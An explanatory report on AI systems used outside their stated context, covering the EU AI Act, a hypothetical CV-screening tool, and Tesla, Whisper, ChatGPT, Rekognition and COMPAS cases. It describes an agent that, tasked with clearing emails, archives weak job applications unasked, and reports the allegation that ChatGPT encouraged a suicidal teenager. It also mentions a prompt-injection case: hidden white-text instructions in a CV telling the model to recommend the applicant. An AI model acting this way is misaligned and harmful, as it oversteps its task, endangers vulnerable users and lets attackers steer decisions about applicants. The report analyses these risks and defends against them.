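- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk

The original developer then stops being the legal "provider" of that system but must help the new provider. Under the amended article, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. This partly answers a complaint by the Brussels think tank CERRE, in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), that nobody had settled how much developers must share. CERRE's paper was written before the final text appeared.

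The duty to help does not apply if the original developer has clearly prohibited customers from turning its system into a high-risk one. A company that ignores such a ban would be responsible for a screening tool without any right under this rule to the documents it needs. It might still be able to obtain them, because Article 25 also requires the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access they will share. This requirement covers suppliers of AI models and has no exception for those that prohibit high-risk uses. CERRE considers it unclear whether a supplier with a valid ban must still cooperate. The parcel company should settle the question in its contract before its engineers build anything.

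Original developers may not find out that a customer has changed the purpose. CERRE points out that the Act does not appear to oblige the customer to tell them, and that a developer with many customers may be unable to monitor every use. The exception for open-source suppliers doesn't solve this problem for general-purpose models, because it excludes them.

### When a general assistant is already high-risk

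Article 25 seems to place a general assistant outside the high-risk category until somebody gives it a high-risk purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is stricter. If the developer presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use, the Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

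Banning a use in the terms of service would not be enough to avoid this. Suppose the developer's terms forbid hiring decisions, but its website describes a customer that halved the time it spends on CVs. The Commission would disregard the ban because the developer promotes the use elsewhere. It wants developers to describe limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all their materials, including contracts and advertising.

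The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, which developers may find hard to rebut. Many developers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the guidelines would not bind a court, and the Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026. The final wording may therefore be milder.

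The draft also complicates the third route in Article 25, which applies only to systems that are not already high-risk. If the developer has advertised the assistant for screening applicants, the parcel company hasn't changed the assistant's purpose. The company might be only a deployer, unless it put its own name on the assistant or substantially modified it. The developer would have to meet the high-risk requirements for hiring, and for every other listed use that its marketing implied.

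A developer would find it very hard to set suitable thresholds for hiring, exam marking and credit scoring all at once. Most developers will probably prefer to exclude the uses they can't support. That would make their products' purposes clearer, but it could also release them from their duty under Article 25 to help customers. The draft's strictness could therefore leave some customers with less information than before.

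### Supplying the context later

NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024 to accompany its risk management framework, lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens, and suggests actions for each. One is confabulation, in which a model confidently produces false statements. The profile has no thresholds for hiring because it covers every sector, but it helps an organisation narrow a broad purpose. It recommends considering whether the users are inside or outside the organisation, how broad the application is, whether the model has been fine-tuned, and which data sources it draws on.

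NIST has also planned a set of security overlays, each adapting its general catalogue of security controls to one type of use. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed separate overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. These categories describe how an organisation uses the technology, not how much harm a security failure could cause. A screening tool and a tool that suggests recipes could both fall under the overlay for assistants, although only the screening tool holds thousands of people's employment histories.

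Developers' usage policies help define a general-purpose model's context of use by prohibiting some uses. In its policies of October 2025, OpenAI prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, without human review. This wording permits a screening tool if a recruiter reviews its output. Under the Commission's draft, human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so such a policy would not exclude hiring from the assistant's intended purpose. Developers revise these policies, so a customer should keep a dated copy of the version it relied on.

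The customer's setup of the assistant gives the most specific context. The customer writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user's request, and decides which data the assistant can read and which tools it can use. CERRE lists revised system prompts, new tools and new data sources among the changes that can alter a system's risk, so the description of the context should include these settings. The parcel company might choose the following settings.

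| Part of the context | Company's setting | How firmly it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Task | System prompt: compare each CV with the five requirements in the advertisement | The model may depart from it, so the company has to test this |
| Applicants | The tool receives only applications for warehouse and driving jobs | Software enforces it |
| Information | No web search and no access to social media | Access rights enforce it |
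| Effects | The tool can add notes to a recruiter's list but cannot reject or email anyone | Access rights enforce it |
| Degree of reliance | A recruiter reads every application | Depends on the recruiters' time |

Restricting a model's permissions is a stronger safeguard than giving it an instruction. A system prompt can tell the model not to reject anyone, but that rule holds only while the model follows it. If the tool has no means of sending a rejection, the model cannot send one even if it misunderstands the instruction. These permissions work much like the measurable limits for a self-driving car.

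As the last row shows, permissions can't ensure that recruiters have time to read every application. At five minutes each, 4,000 applications take 333 hours to read. If the recruiters have only 100 hours, they will read fewer than a third of them and may never see those the tool places near the bottom. The company would then need the much stricter requirements that apply when nobody checks a negative result, as in the van example.

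### The screening tool

Suppose the engineers' first version takes a job description and a batch of CVs, inserts them into a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The CERRE paper considers a nearly identical case and concludes that the company becomes the developer of a high-risk system. The company takes on this role by giving the model a new purpose, even though it leaves the model itself unchanged.

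The tool would still be high-risk if a recruiter made the final decision. The hiring section of the European Commission's draft classes tools that rank candidates as high-risk even when recruiters can override the ranking. It is enough that the output appreciably influences the decision.

The Act exempts some modest tasks, such as preparatory work that does not materially influence the outcome. In the European Commission's examples, a tool can qualify if it schedules interviews, confirms a professional licence against an official register, or organises the contents of CVs in a searchable database. A tool that scores how well a CV suits the job cannot qualify. The exemption also excludes any tool on the high-risk list that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. The parcel company could build a useful database under the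 exemption, but its ranked shortlist would not qualify.

If the assistant was not already high-risk and its developer has not prohibited hiring uses, the duties divide as follows once the high-risk requirements apply.

| Who | Document | Test | Declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Training, testing, capabilities and limits | The model in general, including systemic risks if it is among the most capable | Intended tasks and acceptable uses |
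| Developer of the assistant | Known limitations and failure modes, with technical documentation for the company | Give the company access for its own tests | Which uses it supports or excludes |
| Parcel company, as developer of the tool | Risk management, technical documentation, instructions for use | Accuracy, robustness and bias, against thresholds it has set beforehand | Conformity with the Act, with an entry in the EU database |
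| Parcel company, as deployer | Logs | Monitor the tool during use | Tell applicants and workers' representatives about the tool |

The company appears twice because it both builds and uses the tool. If it sold the tool to a supermarket chain, the chain would become a deployer. The developer of a hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to examine the company's tests before the tool is used.

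Those tests are harder to design than the ones for tuberculosis, because hiring has no equivalent of a sputum test to confirm the right answer. The company can see how well the people it hired have worked, but not how the people it rejected would have done. If it scored the tool against past decisions, it would measure how closely the tool imitates its recruiters, including their prejudices. It could instead ask two experienced recruiters to judge a few hundred old applications against the written requirements, without seeing names or the tool's results.

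The company can test for bias more directly by changing one detail at a time. Suppose its engineers take 200 CVs and prepare two copies of each, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The tool gives the same recommendation for both copies in 186 cases. In the other 14, it favours the man 11 times and the woman three times. If names had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur in about 6% of such tests. The company could not conclude that the tool is biased, but it would be reckless to launch it without repeating the test on more CVs.

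The company also needs to check for problems specific to how it uses the model. The ranking should stay the same when the engineers shuffle the CVs in a batch, since nobody should lose a job because their CV came last. An applicant might also use white text to hide an instruction in her CV telling the model to recommend her. How easily this works depends partly on the model, but the company can remove hidden text before the model receives it.

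### Recruiters who use the ordinary assistant

The position is less clear if the company simply gives all its staff the assistant without building a tool. CERRE describes human resources staff who still rank candidates by hand but use an assistant to summarise CVs, and sometimes to compare candidates' skills and experience. It is uncertain whether this ties the assistant closely enough to recruitment to make the employer the developer of a high-risk system.

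The European Commission's distinction between describing and evaluating helps to some extent. A recruiter gets a description if she asks a general-purpose model to list each applicant's qualifications in a standard format, and an evaluation if she asks which three applicants look strongest. But both requests take only a few seconds to type, and the company's managers may not know which she made.

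CERRE worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into developers of high-risk systems. Companies including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and firms that sell general assistants would benefit from a higher threshold. The worry is still reasonable, because an employer can't carry out a conformity assessment each time somebody summarises a document. But a threshold that applied only to employers that built a dedicated tool would be easy to avoid. An employer could give its recruiters a ready-made ranking prompt to paste into the assistant and get much the same result as it would from a dedicated tool.

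The parcel company can remove most of the doubt by choosing one arrangement. It could allow only descriptive summaries, explain to recruiters how these differ from rankings, and check a sample of their requests. Or it could accept that recruiters want rankings, and build and test a proper tool for producing them. Leaving each recruiter to decide would be the worst option, because applicants would face an untested system that differed from one recruiter to the next.

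### Should duties follow purpose or capability?

Some people conclude from these difficulties that duties for general-purpose models should depend on what a model can do rather than on its intended purpose. Their best argument is that only the model's developer can find and correct certain faults. Suppose a model scores CVs by people writing in a second language slightly too low, so that a screening tool shortlists 27% of them instead of 30%. An employer would need about 3,500 applicants in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that gap in its own results at the usual 5% significance level. The parcel company receives 4,000 applications a year in total. Hundreds of employers could use the same model for years without noticing the fault, but its developer could find it with one large test and correct it for everyone.

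Defenders of intended purpose reply that harm arises only in use, and that the same capability can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. In the European Commission's draft, a system that compares a person's CV with a vacancy and suggests improvements to the applicant is not high-risk, but one that makes much the same comparison to rank applicants for the employer is. A developer that looked only at the capability could not tell how accurate the comparison had to be, and if it applied the stricter requirement to both systems, the one for applicants would have to meet a higher standard than it needed.

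The case for basing requirements on a model's capabilities is strongest where the danger is similar in every use. A model that can help somebody write malicious software may still do so inside a screening tool that accepts free text, and the employer is in no position to assess this. The case is much weaker for setting thresholds, because even a perfect account of the model's abilities would not settle whether the parcel company can tolerate a gap of three percentage points between two groups of applicants.

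It therefore makes sense to place each duty with the firm that can find the fault and act on it, as the Act partly does with its separate rules for models and systems. The developer should test the model for general weaknesses, and the firm that gives it a purpose should decide how much those weaknesses matter and test the finished tool. In the example above, the developer would have to tell employers about the undervalued CVs so that they could test for the problem instead of waiting for it to show up in the results.

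This division is less clear in practice. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes model developers, firms that fine-tune models, firms that integrate them into products, and deployers. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles in the Act. Each additional firm could fail to pass on a warning about second-language CVs.

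### Agents that choose their own subtasks

An agent is a system that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as email or a web browser. Agents weaken the assumption, shared by both sides of the dispute, that a person decides what the model will be used for. A manager at the parcel company might ask an agent to clear a backlog of 600 emails. If some are job applications and the agent archives those that look weak, it has screened applicants, although neither the manager nor the developer intended it to.

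CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their behaviour. The manager did not knowingly change the agent's purpose, and the developer may have excluded hiring from its permitted uses. The European Commission would assess an agent's linked actions as a whole, so that a developer could not avoid the rules by splitting a hiring tool into harmless-looking parts. But this applies only if the actions together serve an "intended" high-risk purpose, which is missing here.

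Capability tests would help somewhat. A developer could check how often its agent starts evaluating people when nobody has asked it to, and fix the worst cases. But the developer could not test every inbox and instruction, and an agent that plans better may find more ways to reach its goal.

Deployers can instead set requirements for actions rather than purposes. The parcel company can decide that no agent may archive an application, contact an applicant or change a personnel record without a named person's approval, and it can do so without predicting every purpose an agent might adopt. It can enforce much of this through access rights, for example by sending applications to a separate mailbox that general office agents cannot open. An agent could still come across an application forwarded to the wrong address, so the company would also need to log what its agents do and read a sample of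 the logs.

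## What goes wrong when a system is used outside its stated context

Out-of-context use is hard to notice because the system usually keeps producing output that looks normal. The developer's test results still hold for the original test conditions, but they may not apply to the new ones. The gaps in the tests depend on what has changed.

| What changes | Example with the tuberculosis software | What the earlier tests no longer show |
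|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Dust from a mine road gets into the X-ray machine | Whether the software can read the images |
| People affected | The van begins to screen children | How well the software recognises disease in them |
| Users | A new operator leaves the threshold at the factory setting | How many misses and false alarms to expect |
| Task | An employer treats a cleared result as proof of good health | Whether the output answers the question at all |
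| Degree of reliance | The clinic's doctor stops reading cleared images | How many of the software's errors reach a patient |

One decision can make several of these changes at once. For example, moving clinic-only software into the van changes the surroundings, the people and the degree of reliance.

### Surroundings: driver assistance on the wrong roads

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car within its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle in front, while the driver supervises. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating it in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit emergency vehicles stopped at accident scenes. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), investigators had enough information to assess 106 crashes of various kinds. In about a quarter of them, the main factor appeared to be that drivers had used the system in conditions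 where the owner's manual warns of limitations, such as rain, snow, ice, and roads other than limited-access highways.

Limited-access highways have no junctions where traffic crosses, so a good safety record on them is weak evidence of how a car will handle vehicles that turn across its path. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, in which a Tesla travelling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic hit the side of a turning lorry. An attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

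Drivers can tell a motorway from a country road, but other limits are much harder to recognise. NHTSA is also investigating Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still needs supervision, because it may fail to detect when poor visibility has impaired it. The inquiry covers nine crashes, one of which NHTSA says was fatal. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a July 2026 letter to Tesla, the agency mentions glare, fog and airborne dust, and suggests that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what the system could handle. NHTSA has not yet established a defect. If it does, a warning in the manual will be a weak defence, because drivers cannot respect a limit they don't know they have crossed.

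### Reliance: Autopilot and the driver's attention

All 16 collisions with emergency and road-maintenance vehicles that NHTSA analysed in 2022 happened on controlled-access highways, so the type of road had little to do with the crashes that started the Autopilot investigation. Where there was video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In nine of the 11 cars with detailed data, the driver got no inattention alert until the last minute before the collision, and in four of those the system gave no alert at all during that period of use. The car checked for hands on the steering wheel, which doesn't establish whether the driver is watching the road.

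When it closed the investigation, the agency had reviewed 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sets aside 489 of them, for example because the other driver was at fault or the data were insufficient, and divides the remaining 467 as follows:

- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to
- 145 in which the car left a slippery road
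- 111 in which the driver had switched off the automatic steering without meaning to, and the car left the road

Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of those it had been visible for at least five seconds. In 82% of the 135 crashes for which they knew the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a role.

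These figures show how the system and its drivers failed together, but not how often. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and according to NHTSA, only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment. The investigation therefore cannot establish whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. NHTSA based its finding on a pattern of avoidable crashes and on a comparison with other manufacturers' systems. Several of those systems let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed assisting. Autopilot resisted manual steering and then switched off, which may have discouraged drivers from staying involved in the driving.

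NHTSA had already investigated Autopilot after a collision with a lorry in May 2016. It closed that inquiry without identifying a defect trend, and noted that Tesla now disabled Autopilot for the rest of a drive if the driver ignored its warnings. That safeguard worked only if the car detected that the driver was inattentive, and the later crashes show that it often didn't.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update. Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened* says the update included extra checks when drivers use automatic steering away from controlled-access highways, and suspension for drivers who are repeatedly inattentive. Four months later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing 20 further crashes. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) also notes that part of the update required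 owners to opt in and let them easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when testers obscured the camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't show whether drivers pay more attention after the update. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada that same month. Many cars sold with it are still on the road.

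### Task: speech recognition in medical notes

Whisper is a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. OpenAI advised against using it in "high-risk domains" and in decisions where errors in the text could lead to serious errors in the outcome. But Burke and Schellmann reported in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (2024) that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool based on Whisper to write up consultations. Nabla, which makes the tool, had adapted the model to medical language and estimated that the tool had transcribed seven million visits.

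The danger is that Whisper sometimes writes sentences nobody spoke. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through it in spring 2023. The speakers were people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a comparison group without it. Because invented text tends to differ between runs, the researchers ran every recording twice, looked for passages that had changed, and checked these by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. This method would miss invented text that was the same both times, so the true rate may be higher.

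About 38% of the invented passages were harmful, for example because they added violence, a false relationship or a health problem. In one case the speaker said only that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and the system added to the transcript that he had killed a number of people.

The 1.4% rate applies to clips that last 10 seconds on average, and a 10-minute consultation contains 60 such clips. If each clip had the same independent chance of containing invented text, 57% of consultations would contain at least one instance, and about 27% would contain a harmful one. These figures illustrate why an error rate that is acceptable for a short voice message may be unacceptable for a medical record. They are not estimates for Nabla's tool, which uses an adapted model on different speakers.

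Standard accuracy tests can miss this fault completely. Engineers usually score speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken. A silent recording contains no spoken words, so the rate can't be calculated. But consultations contain silences, such as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest, and recent tests show that Whisper often produces text for recordings without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which one of the larger versions, large-v3, did so for 40.3% of them. Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 87% for the same version on another set of recordings, and reduced it to 27% by adjusting the model's internal signals (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse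 AutoEncoders*, 2026). The difference between 40% and 87% suggests that the result depends heavily on which sounds the testers choose, which is a good reason to test with recordings from real clinics.

Doctors who use Nabla's product for medical notes are using it as Nabla intended, but OpenAI's results were never meant to support this use, so the evidence for it has to come from Nabla. Nabla told reporters that clinicians had to edit and approve each note. The company also used these edits to measure how often the tool invented content, according to Fox in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*. The edits reveal only the errors that doctors notice. If doctors overlooked half of the inventions, the measured rate would be half the true one, and Nabla could not correct it later because it deleted the original audio to protect patients' data.

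The fault can also spread to other products. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers have trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts. A hospital that buys one of these models may never see OpenAI's warning.

### Task and reliance: a homework assistant as a confidant

People can also gradually change what they use a system for, without deciding to. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They say he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it about his distress, and allege that its replies encouraged him and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use, which required people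 under 18 to have a parent's consent.

In a statement published when the case began, OpenAI said that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew longer. A student who wants help with an essay may need only a few messages, while somebody who treats the chatbot as a friend may talk to it for hours every day for months. A test of single questions about self-harm could give excellent results and still miss the failures that matter most to the second person.

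### Users: face matching at the default setting

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 of the members. Amazon was then selling Rekognition to police forces, and the ACLU argued that a false match could lead to a wrongful search or arrest.

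Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default similarity threshold of 80%, which the company considered suitable for recognising everyday objects but not for identifying people. It recommended 99% for police work. Amazon said it had repeated the comparison at that threshold with a much larger collection of more than 850,000 faces and found no false matches. The ACLU replied that Amazon had chosen the default and that nothing required police officers to change it.

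Both Amazon and the ACLU had a point. Amazon described how the software performs when users follow the company's advice, and the ACLU described how it performs when they don't. The similarity score is also easy to misunderstand, because a score of 80% does not mean an 80% chance that two photographs show the same person.

Searching a larger photograph collection also makes a person more likely to be falsely matched. The ACLU's test involved about 13.4 million comparisons and produced 28 false matches, or roughly one in 480,000. Yet one member of Congress in 19 was wrongly matched. If errors were random and the collection were ten times larger, about four in ten members would be wrongly matched. A police force that enlarges its database therefore needs a stricter threshold to keep false matches from increasing.

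Some police users set no threshold, including the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early customer, which told reporters so in 2019. Its officers saw the most similar faces and judged for themselves. This can be a reasonable way to generate leads, but Amazon's result at a 99% threshold doesn't measure how often this practice misleads officers. Measuring that would require testing the officers and the software together. Amazon suspended police use of its face-matching feature in 2020.

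### People affected: a risk score at sentencing

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard the case of a man whose judge had referred to his COMPAS score at sentencing. The court ruled that judges could consider such scores but not base a sentence on them, and it required a written warning with the scores. Among other things, the warning had to state that the tool was meant to help corrections staff decide on treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges decide on sentences. It also had to state that the tool compared defendants with a national sample, and that nobody had yet completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population.

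The change of population can make the score misleading. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people with a high score in the national sample commit another crime, but only 25 of every 100 do so in one state. The score may still rank people in the right order, but a judge in that state who reads "high" as 40% will overestimate their risk. The change of decision would cause a problem even if the 40% figure were right. A supervision officer would treat a high score as a reason to offer more support, but a judge may treat it as a reason for a longer sentence, although the score does not measure whether prison would make the person less likely to reoffend.

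The warning is honest, but a judge can't do much with it without knowing whether the score is too high or too low for people in Wisconsin. Only a local study could establish that.

Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper, the speech-to-text model, invented text more often when transcribing people whose speech contains long pauses, which are common in aphasia. A stroke ward could therefore get much worse transcripts than Whisper's average results suggest, even if only the speakers differ.

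### Why a good record can make misuse more dangerous

Users stay alert when a system fails every few minutes, but when it works for months they have little reason to keep checking it and may continue to trust it when conditions change. A product's name can strengthen this tendency. NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" could lead Tesla drivers to believe the car was more capable than it was, whereas Tesla's competitors preferred words such as "assist".

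Experiments support this explanation. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications using AI advice of differing quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast X-rays using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of images correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

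The radiologists knew they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on their answers, so the size of the effect may differ in a hospital. But their expertise clearly did not make them immune, so a clinic should not assume that its doctor will catch the software's mistakes.

Improving the software could leave more people undiagnosed if the doctor comes to trust it too much. The software misses 20 of the 200 people with tuberculosis among every 1,000 patients. If the doctor finds 80% of those 20 herself, four go undiagnosed. Suppose a new version misses only 10, but the doctor has come to trust it and finds just 40% of them. Six people then go undiagnosed.

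The clinic therefore has to retest the doctor and the software together after every improvement. This is not a reason for developers to make their systems worse, since the new version would save lives if the doctor's attention fell less sharply. The drop in attention is likely to do more harm outside the stated context, because the user has learned to trust the system on cases that it handles well. A doctor who has seen the software read hundreds of adult X-rays correctly may not check it more carefully when it reads a child's.

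### Which misuse should a developer foresee?

A developer must plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, so it has an incentive to call any harmful use unforeseeable. NHTSA took a fairly strict view in its 2022 analysis of Autopilot, writing that a driver's misuse of a vehicle does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the misuse is foreseeable from the system's design or operation.

Developers can foresee a type of behaviour much more easily than a particular accident. In April 2019, a driver using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Tesla went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked car with two people standing beside it, killing one of them. Nobody could have predicted that sequence, but every car manufacturer knows that drivers reach for their phones. A jury found Tesla 33% responsible, and a judge upheld the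 $243 million verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury's finding suggests that a driver can be mostly to blame for misuse that the developer should still have planned for.

In July 2026, while the appeal was pending, business groups asked the court to overturn the verdict. They argue that the verdict would force manufacturers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). This worry is partly justified, because a jury looking back at an accident can always think of another safeguard. It is less convincing when competitors already had a better safeguard, and NHTSA described Tesla as an outlier for combining weak checks on driver attention with a system that drivers could use so freely.

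Advertising also affects what a developer should expect. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) quotes marketing material from 2021 that described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The department decided in December 2025 that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law, and Tesla stopped using it in its California marketing. A company that advertises a car this way should expect that drivers may stop watching the road.

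In its filing in the Raine case, OpenAI described the boy's use of ChatGPT as both unintended and "unforeseeable". The use may have been unintended, but it is hard to accept that it was unforeseeable. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users at the time. Even a very rare use is foreseeable when a product has so many users, and often only the developer has the records to count it.

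Developers who plan for a misuse have to make the product safe when people misuse it that way, but they don't have to make it good at that use. For example, OpenAI has to make sure that ChatGPT responds safely when somebody in a crisis treats it as a therapist, and has to test this in conversations as long as the ones people actually have.

Some uses are impossible to foresee. If a museum ran an X-ray of an Egyptian mummy through the tuberculosis software and published a false diagnosis, few people would blame the company. But after three museums complained, the company would know about the practice and could add a sentence to its instructions. Companies therefore need to update their lists of foreseeable misuses using complaints, usage records and accidents, including those that involve competitors' products.

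### The case for off-label use

Off-label use can do a lot of good. In medicine it is common for children and people with rare diseases, because companies may never pay for the necessary trials. If doctors kept strictly to the label, many of these patients would get no treatment. The same problem could arise with AI systems. A rule against all out-of-context use would cause some harm from relying on automation too little, which the text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards calls "disuse".

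Suppose the tuberculosis software is approved only for clinics, and the van serves a district with no radiologist. The van could use the software to find up to 90% of cases, though with many false alarms, and without it there would be no screening. An official who refused because the instructions mention only clinics would be following the rules but leaving people with tuberculosis undiagnosed.

Medicine also shows when such uses are safe. In *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (2016), Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues followed 46,021 patients in Quebec. Patients had harmful side effects at about the same rate with off-label uses backed by strong scientific evidence as with approved uses, but the rate was 54% higher with off-label uses that lacked such evidence. The study was not an experiment, so these patients may have differed from the others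 in ways the researchers could not measure. Still, the result suggests that the danger depends more on the strength of the evidence for a use than on whether the label includes it.

Medicine has another protection that AI systems often lack, which is that a doctor who prescribes off-label is a named professional who has examined the patient, can stop the treatment, and may have to answer for the result. When a manager extends software to a new group, the decision may affect thousands of people who have never met her and don't know about it. The people at risk may not even be users. For example, the two people beside the parked car in Key Largo had no say in how the driver used Autopilot.

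The screening programme could therefore defend using the software in the van if the law allowed it and the medical director made the decision in her own name. She would need evidence from people like those screened in the van, or at least a plan to collect it, such as sending a sample of cleared images to a remote radiologist. She should tell the people being screened that the software is on trial there, and set a date to stop using it unless the results support continuing. NIST's advice to review and document off-label uses is a start, but recording only the reasons for going ahead would not protect the next patient. The programme should also ask the company to test the software for screening and add screening to its intended purpose, so that an untested use does not continue for years as an exception.

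## Keeping use within the stated context and reassessing when it changes

A test supports only the use it covered. To keep a system within that use, developers and deployers can apply measures ranging from locks built into the software to warnings in the manual. Locks are more dependable because a warning works only if somebody reads, understands and follows it, which a tired or hurried user may not do. Article 9 of the EU AI Act puts measures in a similar order. Developers must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. CEN's draft standard on risk management has a clause on the same idea, called the "hierarchy of risk control".

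### Designs that prevent other uses

The tuberculosis company could tie each licence to a specific X-ray machine, or have the software withhold its result until a doctor has entered her own reading. Withholding the result would stop the clinic's doctor from skipping images the software has cleared, and would also make the clinic's version useless in a van where nobody reads the images.

But a lock can act only on what the software can detect. The software can check that the doctor has typed "normal", but not that she looked at the image first, and on a busy afternoon she may type it 40 times to unlock 40 results. Locks can also block good uses. If the clinic's X-ray machine breaks and the software won't work with the replacement, patients will have to wait until the company changes the licence.

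A location limit that kept Autopilot from starting on unsuitable roads could have prevented some of its crashes, but not the collisions with emergency vehicles that NHTSA analysed, because those happened on the right type of road.

The European Parliament and Council legally require technical measures against one type of misuse. Since 2 December 2026, a developer may not supply an AI system in the EU if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make realistic intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this. The recitals mention training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A ban in the terms of service alone would presumably not be enough.

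### Checks that reject unsuitable inputs

Within the intended use, an automatic check rejects individual inputs that fall outside the system's limits, such as an X-ray with too few pixels. These checks take few resources and are easy to test. They fail when the information in the file is wrong, for instance because an operator typed 1981 instead of 2018 as a child's year of birth. They also catch only problems that somebody anticipated.

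Engineers can catch other problems by adding an out-of-distribution detector, which detects unfamiliar inputs. Without one, the tuberculosis software will give every image a score, even an X-ray of a knee.

One common method of detecting unfamiliar images uses a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that the network computes to summarize an image before giving its final score. Engineers store the lists for the training images. The detector then measures how far a new image's list is from the nearest stored lists and rejects the image if the distance exceeds a cutoff. A simpler method treats an uncertain score as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. This is less reliable because a network can give a very confident score to an image unlike anything in its training data.

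Measuring distance also misses some unsuitable images. The network learns to keep the details that separate tuberculosis from healthy lungs and to discard much of the rest. If the differences between a child's chest and an adult's are among the discarded details, the two lists will be close together and the detector will accept the child's X-ray. An image can also resemble the training data and still get the wrong result. For example, a very early case may look like thousands of healthy lungs in the training data, so the detector will accept it.

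Setting the cutoff also involves a compromise. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 images from the van are unsuitable, and the detector catches 40 of them while wrongly rejecting 1% of the suitable ones. It will reject about 140 images, of which 100 are fine. Staff who find that most rejections are mistaken may start to override them all. A looser cutoff that wrongly rejects only 0.1% of suitable images would reduce the mistaken rejections to about 10, but the detector might then catch only 25 of the 50 unsuitable images.

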